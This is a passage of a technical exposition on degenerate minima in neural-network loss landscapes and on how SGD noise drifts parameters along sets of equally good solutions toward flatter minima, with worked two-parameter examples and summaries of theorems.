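| Quadratic growth | L(θ) − L* ≥ (μ/2) · dist(θ, Γ)² | The loss grows at least quadratically with that distance |

Rebjock and Boumal (2024), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that the Morse–Bott property and these three conditions are locally equivalent if the loss has continuous second derivatives. Passing from one to another may require a smaller neighbourhood and a smaller μ, though the reduction in μ can be arbitrarily small. For the two-parameter loss L = ½(xy − 1)², the squared gradient norm is 2(x² + y²)L, so the PŁ condition holds near every point of the hyperbola xy = 1.

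Under the PŁ condition, training can be fast even though H has zero eigenvalues. Under gradient flow the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μ(L − L*), so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

Surprisingly, an inequality about slopes forces the minimizers to form a manifold. From a minimizer near θ*, a small step s along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ > 0 raises the loss by about ½λs² and produces a gradient of length about λs, so PŁ implies λ ≥ μ. Eigenvalues vary continuously and cannot jump from 0 to μ, so H has the same rank at all nearby minimizers. Rebjock and Boumal then consider the points near θ* where the gradient has no component in the range of H at θ*. These points form a manifold with the same dimension as the null space. Near Γ the gradient lies almost entirely in that range, so if its component there is zero, the whole gradient is zero. By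 PŁ, every point on the manifold is then a minimizer, so the manifold is Γ.

The theorem can fail without continuous second derivatives. For example, x²y²/(x² + y²) has continuous first but not second derivatives. It satisfies PŁ near the origin, yet its minimizers form a cross. The theorem therefore does not automatically cover ReLU networks, whose losses have kinks.

### Solutions that fit every example

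The model's outputs on all n examples form a vector F(θ) with nC entries, and the zero-error solutions are the points where F(θ) equals the vector of targets. Rebjock and Boumal note that if the Jacobian of F has constant rank r in a neighbourhood of these solutions, they form a manifold of dimension d − r and squared loss has the Morse–Bott property on it. When all nC constraints are independent, the dimension is d − nC, the same as the null-space dimension from the earlier rank count.

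The Jacobian typically has full rank at interpolating solutions. Chemnitz and colleagues state that for almost every training set, the set of interpolating solutions is either empty or a manifold of dimension d − nC. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) explains that the outputs a model can produce at parameters with a rank-deficient Jacobian have zero volume among all possible outputs, so randomly chosen targets are almost surely not among them. This is Sard's theorem, which for a map from d to m dimensions requires about d − m continuous derivatives. Networks with tanh or GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU) activations have enough, although Chemnitz and colleagues state their result for any continuously differentiable network.

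In the two-parameter model, the only exception to "almost every" target is t = 0. The solutions for target t satisfy xy = t, and the Jacobian (y, x) loses rank only at the origin, where the output is 0. The solutions therefore form a smooth curve for every other target.

### A null direction with no other solutions

The simplest failure has a single parameter and the loss ¼x⁴. Its only minimizer is x = 0, where H = 0. The null space is the whole line, but the set of solutions is one point. The linearized recursion predicts that x never moves. Gradient flow actually follows dx/dt = −x³, whose solution is

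x(t) = x₀ / √(1 + 2x₀²t),

which approaches (2t)^(−1/2) from any non-zero starting point. Starting at 1, x is 0.22 at t = 10 and 0.022 at t = 1,000. Under the quadratic loss ½x², it would already be 0.00005 at t = 10. PŁ fails because the squared gradient x⁶ shrinks faster than the loss.

*Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) proves that momentum leaves the exponent of the decay unchanged. Dividing each step by a running average of past gradient sizes speeds up the decay. The average falls more slowly than the gradient at first, but their ratio settles so that x shrinks by a constant factor per step. For ¼x⁴ and an averaging constant of 0.999, this factor is 0.999^(1/4), which halves x about every 2,800 steps.

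A quartic term also limits the random walk in the null space. In the earlier regression example, the loss is ½ + x⁴/8 and single-example SGD takes random steps of size η. The linearized recursion omits the force of x³/2 that pulls x back toward 0. For small η, this force balances the random steps when the average of x⁴ is about η, so x is typically 0.3 from the minimum for η = 0.01. With the same noise and a curvature of 1, the distance would be 0.07.

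### Solution sets that cross

With target 0, the two-parameter loss becomes ½x²y², which is minimized exactly on the two coordinate axes. At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the Hessian is diag(0, a²), and its null space is the direction of the x-axis, as the Morse–Bott property requires. At the origin the Hessian is zero, so its null space is the whole plane, but the loss stays at zero only along the axes. A step of length s from the origin along the diagonal raises the loss by s⁴/8.

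Rebjock and Boumal use the same geometry to explain why a cross is incompatible with PŁ. The gradient is zero along both lines, so H must vanish where they meet. Under PŁ, one eigenvalue would be at least μ at every other nearby minimizer, and because eigenvalues are continuous, it could not be zero at the crossing. In this example the non-zero eigenvalue a² shrinks to zero there, so PŁ fails.

Gradient flow on this loss keeps x² − y² constant. A run from (1, 0.9) therefore ends at (0.44, 0), where the curvature is 0.19 and convergence is exponential. A run from (1, 1) converges to the crossing and slows down as gradient flow does on ¼x⁴.

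Small networks have such crossings too. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) considers a training set in which all targets are equal. Suppose they all equal 1, at least two inputs x differ, and the model is a·tanh(wx + b) + c. The model fits the data if a = 0 and c = 1, for any w and b, or if w = 0 and c = 1 − a·tanh(b), for any a and b. These two families of solutions are two-dimensional sheets that meet where a = w = 0. At (w, b, a, c) = (0, 0, 0, 1), only c affects any output to first order, so H has rank 1 and a three-dimensional null space.

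Crossings are rare among solutions, but training could still tend toward them. In a diagonal linear network, each weight of a linear model is a product uv of two parameters. If the fitted weight is 0, the solutions form the two axes, and the one with the smallest norm is u = v = 0, where the axes cross. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that minimum-norm solutions may be singular in this way, as with sparse vectors or low-rank matrices. Its account of how weight decay moves parameters along the solution set covers only nonsingular points, and convergence to singular ones remains an open problem.

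### Measuring flatness beyond second order

A result from singularity theory, the splitting lemma, separates what the Hessian detects from what it misses. As Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, state it, a smooth change of coordinates near a minimum turns the loss into

L − L* = ‖u‖² + R(v),

where u has as many coordinates as H has rank and v has the rest. The function R is never negative, and its gradient and Hessian vanish at the minimum. The null space matches the solution set exactly when R is zero near the minimum. That is the case on the hyperbola. For ¼x⁴ there is no u at all, and R is the entire loss.

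Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with such degenerate solutions, assigns a number to the combined flatness. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through V(ε), the volume of parameters near the minimum whose loss is within ε of L*. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^ν (−log ε)^(m−1),

where ν is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. A smaller ν means that more low-loss volume remains at small ε. For ½x², the low-loss interval has half-width (2ε)^(1/2), so ν = ½. For ¼x⁴ it has half-width (4ε)^(1/4), so ν = ¼. Lowering ε by a factor of 10,000 narrows the first interval 100-fold but the second only tenfold.

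| Loss and minimum | Rank of H | Learning coefficient ν | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x² at 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| ¼x⁴ at 0 | 0 | ¼ | 1 |
| ½(xy − 1)² on the hyperbola | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| ½x²y² at (1, 0) | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| ½x²y² at (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | 2 |

Under the Morse–Bott property, ν is half the rank of H. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) applies this formula to a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. From one of its critical points to another, the number of free parameters falls by three and ν rises from 7 to 8.5.

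Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank of H is at most 2ν at any local minimum of an analytic loss. Adding R(v) ≥ 0 to ‖u‖² can only shrink the low-loss region, so ν is at least half the rank, its value for ‖u‖² alone. They test the bound on a linear model with 26 parameters, which writes a 10 × 3 matrix of rank 1 as the product of a 10 × 2 and a 2 × 3 matrix. At three exact solutions, 2ν is 14, 21 and 14. Counting independent output gradients gives Hessian ranks of 14, 21 and 12, so the null spaces have 12, 5 and 14 dimensions. At the third solution, the loss is flat to second order along two directions but still restricts the parameters at higher order.

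Computing ν exactly is feasible only for simple models, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling parameters near the minimum. The sampling probability is proportional to e^(−nβL), where β = 1/log n, apart from a term that keeps the samples close to the minimum. The estimate is nβ times the samples' average excess loss. This average is 1/(2nβ) for a quadratic direction and 1/(4nβ) for ¼x⁴, so the estimate recovers ½ and ¼.

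The value of ν in the limit ε → 0 can be misleading for a network that has not fully converged. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴ for small c. In this limit ν is ½, because the curvature is positive. At larger ε the quartic term dominates, and the volume grows as if ν were ¼. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the change happens at a loss of about c⁴ (the paper gives c^(1/4)), which is 0.0001 for c = 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose measuring the coefficient at a finite ε, but they leave open how to choose ε.

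### When the minimum lies at infinity

All of this assumes that a minimizer exists. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, discusses logistic regression with one parameter k and two examples, inputs 1 and 2 with labels 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^k) + log(1 + e^(−2k)), and it has a minimum at k ≈ 0.42 with curvature about 1.08. Now change the first label to 1. The data become separable, meaning that some k classifies both examples correctly, and the loss becomes

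log(1 + e^(−k)) + log(1 + e^(−2k)).

This function decreases for every k and approaches 0 only as k goes to infinity, so it has no minimizer θ* at which to compute a null space. For large k, the loss, the slope and the curvature are all about e^(−k). Gradient flow then gives k ≈ log t, so at t = 1,000 the loss and the curvature are both about 0.001. A direction that is curved at the start of training keeps getting flatter but never becomes exactly null. Sontag uses e^(−x) to show that a slope proportional to the loss does not guarantee that a minimizer exists. PŁ is stronger, since it requires the slope to shrink no faster than the square root of the excess loss.

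### How the null space turns

Even where the Morse–Bott property holds, the null space at a single point does not describe the whole solution set. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions*, observe that the tangent and normal spaces vary continuously along the set, as do the largest and smallest non-zero curvatures. On the hyperbola, the null direction turns by 31 degrees between (1, 1) and (2, ½).

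This turning limits how far a straight step can go. Starting at (2, ½), one step of length 1 along the null direction raises the loss to 0.028. Ten steps of length 0.1, each along the direction (x, −y) at the current point, raise it to only 0.00014. A short gradient-descent correction after each step would remove most of the remaining loss.

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a method for large networks, Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC). HNC starts from a trained network (the anchor) and looks for other networks that compute nearly the same outputs. Each iteration takes a step within the current null space and then a few gradient-descent steps to restore the outputs. If the loss remains too high, the method recomputes the null space at the current weights.

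Huang and colleagues follow the flat directions of a function-matching loss rather than those of the training loss, because training stops before the training loss's gradient reaches zero. The function-matching loss is half the mean squared difference from the anchor's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The anchor minimizes this loss exactly, so the gradient there is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The Hessian of the training loss had several hundred negative eigenvalues at each anchor. They compared the two losses over 300 steps along the flat direction in which the training loss rises fastest. Following the training loss's flat directions raised the training loss about tenfold, whereas following those of the function-matching loss kept the training loss within 10 per cent of its starting value.

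Their most detailed experiments used recurrent networks, which update a hidden state at every time step. Each had 64 tanh units and 4,611 parameters and had to remember the last non-zero input on each of three channels. After ordinary training, the networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable hidden states, arranged like the corners of a cube. Moving the weights along flat directions without a goal made these stable states disappear. The hidden state kept drifting within eight separate regions, but the outputs stayed correct. Steering the walk towards different internal representations or dynamics changed the networks more, with less movement of the weights. All the networks in their comparison solved the task with accuracy above 0.999.

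Recomputing the null space mattered most for large steps. In walks with a fixed step size, more frequent recomputation always gave a lower loss, and some large-step walks diverged when it was too infrequent. The restoring steps helped less. At the largest step size, taking twelve restoring steps per iteration reduced the final training loss from 6.6 to 3.6 times the anchor's value.

These walks show that a connected low-loss region extends well beyond a single tangent space, but not that every point in it is an exact solution. The undirected walks treated a direction as flat if its eigenvalue was below a thousandth of the largest, which can include directions with nonzero curvature. The networks also match the anchor only on a finite set of inputs. For example, when input pulses became weaker than in training, two of the altered networks lost accuracy before the anchor did.

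### Spectra without a gap

The recurrent networks are small enough for Huang and colleagues to compute all 4,611 eigenvalues of the function-matching Hessian. A few directions account for most of the curvature. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Across five trained networks it averaged 23.2, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The remaining eigenvalues fall off gradually, spanning a factor of about a billion, and no break in the spectrum marks where the sharp directions end. The participation ratio therefore doesn't show that the other 4,588 directions are null.

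| Cut-off, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Flat directions (median) | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,896 | 62.8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4,145 | 89.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% |

Any of these rows could define the null space. The steered walks avoid a sharp boundary by multiplying the step's component along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), but this still requires choosing μ. With μ at 10⁻⁹ of the largest eigenvalue, neither the outputs nor the internal representation changed. Raising it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ made the network change faster but clearly increased the training loss.

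The Hessian eigenvalues of deep linear networks can form cleaner groups. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives the exact numbers of dominant, bulk and zero eigenvalues for the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, and the dominant ones are larger than the bulk by a factor of about the number of layers. Real networks lack such clean groups. Arjevani suggests this is because they are near a highly symmetric reference configuration that has a large exact null space, and departing from it breaks the symmetry and spreads out the eigenvalues.

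Larger models add numerical problems. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports eigenvalues that stay below a power-law curve for a version of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. It calculates them only for the singular values of the weight matrices, one layer at a time, and rounding errors can turn true zeros into small non-zero numbers. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the spectrum of a 120-billion-parameter language model from ten iterations of an approximate method, which is too few to count null directions. The large negative eigenvalues in the estimate also show that the model was not at a minimum of the loss on the text used.

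Some cut-offs have a clear meaning. For image classifiers, Huang and colleagues counted a direction as flat if a step of 1 per cent of the weight norm raised the function-matching loss by at most 0.05. The share of flat directions grew with network width and shrank with the number of classes. Muta and Imaizumi suggest placing the cut-off after the 2ν largest eigenvalues, since H cannot have more than 2ν non-zero ones. In their GELU networks, estimates of 2ν were roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, but the results for ReLU networks, which are not analytic, did not clearly support the bound.

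A direction with curvature λ has a relaxation time of 1/(ηλ), which suggests another cut-off for training dynamics, a curvature of 1/(ηT) for a run of T steps. Directions with lower curvature would take longer than the run to relax. In a recurrent network whose largest eigenvalue is the median, 10.8, a run of 100,000 steps at η = 0.01 would put this cut-off at 0.001, or about 10⁻⁴ of the largest eigenvalue. Roughly 4,145 directions would then count as flat. A run ten times as long would reduce that number to about 3,684.

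## How can noise in the range move the parameters along the null space?

Noise in the range keeps the parameters slightly away from the minimum. There, the loss has a small slope along directions that are flat at the minimum, because the curvature differs from one minimizer to the next. On average, this slope moves the parameters towards lower curvature by an amount of order η² per step. Over many steps, the parameters can move far along a set of equally good solutions, as long as the noise persists.

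### What the quadratic model leaves out

At zero training error, label noise acts only in the range, so θ∥ never changes under the linearized recursion once a network fits every example. But in experiments by Blanc and colleagues, label noise kept changing the functions computed by small ReLU networks long after the training error had fallen almost to zero.

The prediction fails because the recursion uses the Hessian of a single minimum everywhere. This treats the valley as equally sharp along its length, whereas real valleys widen and narrow. For instance, along the hyperbola of minimizers of ½(xy − 1)², the sharpness is 4.25 at (2, ½) and 2 at (1, 1).

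At the two points 0.07 to either side of (2, ½) along the range direction, the true loss has a slope of about 0.009 along the null direction (2, −½), scaled to unit length. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so from either point it moves the parameters towards (1, 1), where the valley is wider. In the quadratic approximation, both slopes are zero.

### The push in a valley of changing width

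Wei and Schwab, in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, calculate the average push with a simplified loss. Near a set of minimizers they write

L = L* + ½ Σᵢ θᵢ² λᵢ(θ∥),

where the θᵢ are the coordinates in the range. Each range direction has a curvature λᵢ, as before, but λᵢ now depends on the position θ∥ along the valley floor. The floor is level, since L = L* wherever all the θᵢ are zero.

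Differentiating with respect to θ∥ gives the slope along the floor:

∇∥L = ½ Σᵢ θᵢ² ∇λᵢ.

The push along the null space depends on the squares of the θᵢ, so positive and negative displacements contribute equally, and fluctuations that average to zero can produce a nonzero average push. Each ∇λᵢ consists of third derivatives of the loss, taken twice along θᵢ and once along the null space, so a second-order expansion doesn't include the effect.

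To find the average push, suppose that the gradient noise along direction i has variance kλᵢ. For small η, each θᵢ then settles at the variance ηk/2 found earlier. The expected step along the floor is

−η · ½ Σᵢ (ηk/2) ∇λᵢ = −(η²k/4) ∇T,

where T = Σᵢ λᵢ is the trace of H. To leading order, this step changes the trace by

−(η²k/4) ‖∇T‖².

The trace therefore falls on average until the parameters reach a point where its gradient along the floor is zero. For minibatch noise, Wei and Schwab take k = (1/B)(1 − B/n), so the trace changes by about −(η²/4B)‖∇T‖² per step when the data set is much larger than the batch. One factor of η comes from the step size and the other from the variance of the fluctuations. Halving the learning rate cuts the drift per step to a quarter, and doubling the batch size halves it.

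Averaging the loss over the fluctuations gives the same result. At a fixed position on the floor, the fluctuations raise the loss by an average of ½ Σᵢ λᵢ(ηk/2) = (ηk/4)T. The average loss therefore varies with T along the floor, and a gradient descent step on it is −(η²k/4)∇T. This shortcut works because the variance ηk/2 is the same everywhere along the floor.

Individual curvatures can rise while their sum falls. The expected change in λᵢ is −(η²k/4)∇λᵢ·∇T, which is positive if λᵢ decreases along the gradient of the trace T.

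### When the calculation applies

The valley form requires a connected set of minimizers, and Wei and Schwab also treat the eigenvectors of H as constant within the region that one step covers. The eigenvectors rotate along the hyperbola, but the more general theory below gives the same drift without assuming they are constant.

The calculation also assumes that Σ is proportional to H with a steady k, which label noise provides at zero error. Under squared loss, ordinary minibatch noise fades as the fit improves, and the drift stops when the noise vanishes. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports the same effect in networks without nonlinearities, where diffusion along a component of the target vanishes once the network has learned that component, unless the labels are noisy.

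Finally, the fluctuations in the range have to reach their stationary variance before the parameters move far along the null space. Relaxation takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, while the drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(η²k). *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes training with label noise as fast fluctuations across the zero-error manifold and a slower drift along it. This separation of timescales can fail for near-null directions. If a direction relaxes as slowly as the parameters drift, its variance is still below ηk/2, and it contributes less to the drift than it would at full variance.

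Wei and Schwab tested the dependence on η with the four-parameter loss

|θ₃ + θ₄| θ₁² + |θ₃ + 2θ₄| θ₂²,

whose curvatures change at a constant rate along the floor. At each learning rate they let θ₁ and θ₂ settle for 1,000 steps and then measured how the trace changed over another 1,000. The change was proportional to η².

### The drift in the two-parameter example

For the loss ½(xy − 1)², the drift follows from an exact identity. At every step, let the target be 1 + ξ, where ξ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noisy residual is r = xy − 1 − ξ, and the SGD update is

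x ← x − ηry,  y ← y − ηrx.

Squaring both and subtracting makes the terms in ηrxy cancel, which leaves

x² − y² ← (1 − η²r²)(x² − y²).

Hofmann (2026) uses this identity in *The Map Behind the Flow* to study training with and without noise. The imbalance x² − y² specifies the position along the hyperbola, where the trace of H is √((x² − y²)² + 4). The minimum therefore gets flatter as the imbalance shrinks.

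On the hyperbola, r² = 1, so with η = 0.01 each step multiplies the imbalance by 0.9999, and the imbalance halves in about (ln 2)/η² ≈ 6,900 steps. Fluctuations of xy raise the average of r² by about 2 per cent, which shortens this time slightly. The range component relaxes in about 1/(0.01 × 4.25) ≈ 24 steps, nearly 300 times faster. Starting from (2, ½), the parameters move as follows.

| Steps | x² − y² | Position on the valley floor | Trace of H |
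|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 |
| 6,900 | 1.88 | (1.52, 0.66) | 2.74 |
| 13,900 | 0.94 | (1.25, 0.80) | 2.21 |
| 27,700 | 0.23 | (1.06, 0.94) | 2.01 |

At the start, the label noise moves the parameters back and forth across the valley by about 0.02 per step, while the drift along the valley is only 0.00009 per step. The drift matters over thousands of steps because it is always in the same direction, while the curvature of the walls cancels the movements across the valley.

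Without label noise, the residual r is xy − 1, which goes to zero as training converges. From (2.17, 0.5) with η = 0.01, it starts at 0.085 and shrinks by about 5 per cent per step. By the time the residual reaches zero, the imbalance has fallen by less than 0.001 per cent, and it then stops changing.

Hofmann also works out the drift rate near the flattest minimum at larger learning rates. If the label noise has variance σ² and is small, the logarithm of the imbalance falls by

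η²σ²/(1 − η)

per step on average, for η below 1. The factor 1/(1 − η) appears because large steps make the range fluctuate more, and at η = 0.5 it doubles the rate. With Gaussian label noise, an occasional very large residual can increase the imbalance, but the average logarithm is still negative. In simulations with σ between 0.01 and 0.08, the measured rates matched the formula closely.

### Drift from ordinary minibatches

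The identity does not depend on where the noise comes from. If we replace the label noise with the two training examples used earlier, with targets ½ and 3/2, and draw one per step, the residual on the hyperbola is ±½. The imbalance then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η²/4 at every step and halves in about 27,700 steps. Blanc and colleagues show more generally that SGD with label noise is equivalent to plain SGD on a data set that contains each input twice, with one label shifted up and the other down. They suggest that data that are hard to fit may have a similar effect without added noise.

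*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) extends the argument to any loss with a rescaling symmetry between two parameters u and w, like the one between a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The paper approximates SGD by a continuous-time equation with random forces. In this model, |u² − w²| decays at a rate of η²C/B per step, where C is the variance across examples of the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uw. The equation for the imbalance u² − w² contains no random force, because every example's gradient is perpendicular to the direction of the symmetry.

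Weight decay also shrinks the imbalance exponentially, so in this respect SGD's noise acts like a penalty on the weights. When u and w are vectors, as in a ReLU network with several inputs and outputs, SGD's noise balances the strength of the gradient noise in the two layers, and the layers' norms end up only approximately equal. In a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units that Ziyin and colleagues trained on noisy labels, the noise strengths balanced and the norms came close to each other.

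Their result also shows why a small learning rate does not make the effect negligible. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance forever, whereas SGD removes it for any η > 0 if C stays above zero, and lowering η only makes the removal take longer.

### Proving the drift near one minimum

Blanc and colleagues gave the first general proof, for squared loss with label noise. Their result concerns the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output, (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖². When the loss is ½(fᵢ − tᵢ)², this equals the trace of H at zero training error. They start SGD within η^0.5 of a zero-error solution θ* and follow it for η^(−1.6) steps.

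If the trace has a nonzero slope along the null space at θ*, the parameters end up at least a constant times η^0.4 away from θ*, and the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4. A drift of order η² per step over η^(−1.6) steps gives this exponent. If the slope is zero, the parameters remain within η^0.44 of θ*. Both statements hold with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as η shrinks.

The distance η^0.4 goes to zero with the learning rate η, so the theorem covers a shorter stretch of the valley as η shrinks. The two-parameter example below shows this.

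| η | Steps for the range to relax | Steps covered by the theorem, η^(−1.6) | Fall in x² − y² over those steps | Steps to halve x² − y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 1,600 | 15% | 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 240 | 63,000 | 6% | 690,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2,400 | 2.5 million | 2.5% | 69 million |

The limitation arises because Blanc and colleagues expand the loss around a single point θ*, and the expansion stops being accurate once the parameters move away from it.

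### A guarantee for longer runs

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, remove this restriction by repeating the local analysis around a sequence of reference points. They compare SGD with gradient descent on the regularized loss

L(θ) + ηk R(θ),

where k is the variance of the label noise divided by B. For small η, R is ¼ tr H, so this is the average loss from the valley calculation. At larger learning rates R also takes account of the exact variance in the range, ηk/(2 − ηλ). In the two-parameter example this raises the initial drift by the 2 per cent found above.

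Around each reference point, the SGD parameters equal the path of gradient descent on the regularized loss plus a mean-zero fluctuation and a small error. The fluctuation obeys the linearized recursion from the earlier sections. The third derivative of the loss turns the fluctuation's covariance into the average push −η²k∇R. After a limited number of steps, the reference point moves further along the path. Each such move lowers the regularized loss by at least a fixed amount, so there can only be finitely many before the path comes close to a stationary point.

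The theorem guarantees that training comes close to a stationary point of the regularized loss after a number of steps that is polynomial in the desired accuracy. Damian and colleagues first divide the regularized loss by ηk. Otherwise the theorem would be nearly trivial, because the regularizer is so weak that every minimizer of L would count as nearly stationary. They assume that the model is smooth, η stays a fixed margin below the stability limit, and training starts near a solution with almost zero loss. The theorem does not show that the parameters stay near the stationary point afterwards.

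Unlike the earlier analysis, this one does not need η to be small compared with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H. Near-null directions do not reach their stationary variance in the time available, but Damian and colleagues bound the resulting error. This matters for trained networks, whose Hessian eigenvalues approach zero without a gap.

### Following the end point of gradient flow

The most complete description comes from Li, Wang and Arora, who follow training for a number of steps proportional to η⁻² and let η go to zero. Over this time the parameters drift a distance that does not shrink with η. Their main tool is the map Φ, which sends each point θ to the point where gradient flow from θ ends. If θ is near the manifold of minimizers Γ, then Φ(θ) lies on Γ.

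In the two-parameter example, gradient flow conserves x² − y², so Φ(x, y) is the point on the hyperbola of minima with the same x² − y² as (x, y). For (2.17, 0.5), this point is (2.162, 0.463), where gradient descent with η = 0.1 ended in the earlier test. The identity for x² − y² is therefore an exact equation for how Φ changes under SGD.

Every point on a gradient-flow path has the same end point, so Φ does not change in the direction of the gradient:

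∂Φ(θ) ∇L(θ) = 0,

where ∂Φ is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ. The fast motion back towards the valley floor therefore disappears if one follows Φ(θₜ) instead of θₜ.

On Γ, ∂Φ is the projector onto the null space, I − HH†. Points on Γ are their own end points, so ∂Φ v = v for any direction v along Γ. Differentiating ∂Φ∇L = 0 at a minimizer in an arbitrary direction u gives ∂Φ H u = 0, because the other term contains the gradient, which is zero there. ∂Φ therefore maps every vector in the range to zero. Li and colleagues assume that the directions along Γ fill the whole null space, so these two properties determine ∂Φ completely.

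Now consider an SGD step, −η(∇L + ζ), where ζ is the gradient noise. Expanding Φ to second order gives three terms for its change over the step. The gradient term, −η∂Φ∇L, is zero, and the linear noise term, −η∂Φζ, averages to zero. The second-order term averages to ½η²∂²Φ[Σ], where ∂²Φ[Σ] is the sum of the second derivatives of Φ weighted by the entries of Σ. The average drift per step is therefore of order η² and comes from the curvature of Φ.

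*Solutions of a Stochastic Differential Equation Forced Onto a Manifold* (Katzenberger, 1991) had already derived an equation for the limit of random processes that a strong drift forces onto a manifold of its fixed points. SGD fits this setting because, over η⁻² steps, the total strength of the gradient term grows like 1/η, while the accumulated variance of the noise stays of order 1. Katzenberger's equation contains the derivatives of Φ but does not express them in terms of the loss. Li and colleagues supply these formulas and replace a condition of his theorem that is hard to verify for SGD.

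### The limiting equation

Let t be the number of steps times η², and let P = I − HH† be the null-space projector. Write ∇³L[M] for the vector of third derivatives of the loss, summed over two of their three indices with the entries of a matrix M as weights. Li and colleagues prove that, as η goes to zero, SGD converges in distribution to a process Y on Γ that obeys

dY = Σ∥^½ dW − ½H†∇³L[Σ∥] dt − P∇³L[H†Σ⊥∥] dt − ½P∇³L[S] dt.

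Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Σ∥ is the covariance of the noise in the null space, Σ⊥ is the covariance of the noise in the range, and Σ⊥∥ is the covariance between the two. The matrix S solves HS + SH = Σ⊥.

| Term | Name | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Σ∥^½ dW | Tangent noise | No noise in the null space |
| −½H†∇³L[Σ∥] dt | Tangent noise compensation | No noise in the null space, or Γ is flat |
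| −P∇³L[H†Σ⊥∥] dt | Mixed regularization | Noise in the two parts is uncorrelated, or Γ is flat |
| −½P∇³L[S] dt | Normal regularization | No noise in the range, or curvature does not change along Γ |

The tangent noise is the random walk in the null space that Mulayoff and Michaeli found for regular minima. A random step straight along the null space leaves Γ wherever Γ bends, and the compensation term returns the process to Γ. This term lies in the range and depends only on the shape of Γ, so it is the same for any two losses with the same minimizers.

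The mixed term appears when the same batches push the parameters in both the range and the null space. A displacement in the range takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to die out, and during that time it remains correlated with the displacement in the null space. To first order in η, their covariance is ηH†Σ⊥∥. Where Γ bends, a displacement in both subspaces produces a gradient along the null space, and its effect adds up over many steps.

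The normal term generalizes the push from the valley calculation to noise of any shape. In the eigenvector basis of H, the entries of S are Σᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), and ηS is the covariance of the fluctuations in the range. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) interprets the drift along Γ as descent on the inner product of H with a matrix derived from the noise, treating this matrix as fixed. Because the matrix can change along Γ, the drift need not be the gradient of any single function.

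Label noise simplifies the equation considerably. With Σ = kH, the blocks Σ∥ and Σ⊥∥ are zero, so the first three terms vanish. S is (k/2)HH†, and the normal term becomes −(k/4)P∇³L[HH†]. Replacing HH† by the identity matrix does not change this, because third derivatives taken entirely along Γ are zero. Since ∇³L[I] is the gradient of the trace, the limit is

dY/dt = −¼ P∇tr(kH).

Although each SGD step is noisy, the path along Γ becomes deterministic as η goes to zero, and the trace of H decreases along it.

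The factor ¼ agrees with the valley calculation, and the two-parameter example confirms it. At (2, ½) the gradient of the trace x² + y² is (4, 1), and its null-space component is about (3.53, −0.88). Multiplying this component by −¼ and by η² = 0.0001 gives a step of (−0.000088, 0.000022), which lowers x² − y² by 0.000375. The exact identity gives the same decrease, 0.0001 × 3.75. In an informal explanation at the start of their paper, Li and colleagues write ½ instead of ¼ because they take the variance in the range to be twice its actual value.

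The shape of Γ alone does not determine where the drift leads. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* gives an example with label noise, using a two-parameter loss whose minimizers form an ellipse. SGD moves along the ellipse towards flatter minimizers. The trace of H is smallest at the two ends of the long axis, where the ellipse itself bends most sharply.

### What the limit requires

The theorem assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives, that H has the same rank everywhere on Γ, and that gradient flow from nearby points ends on Γ. ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition, and the rank condition fails at points where sets of solutions cross. The theorem also does not apply to a cross-entropy loss that has no minimizer, because Γ does not exist in that case.

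The theorem also does not specify how small η has to be. For any fixed set of eigenvalues, relaxation is much faster than drift when η is small enough, but the η used in training may be too large. With η = 0.1, the drift timescale η⁻² is only 100 steps, while a direction with curvature 0.001 needs 10,000 steps to relax. The limit is therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of SGD's drift than to its speed in a large network.

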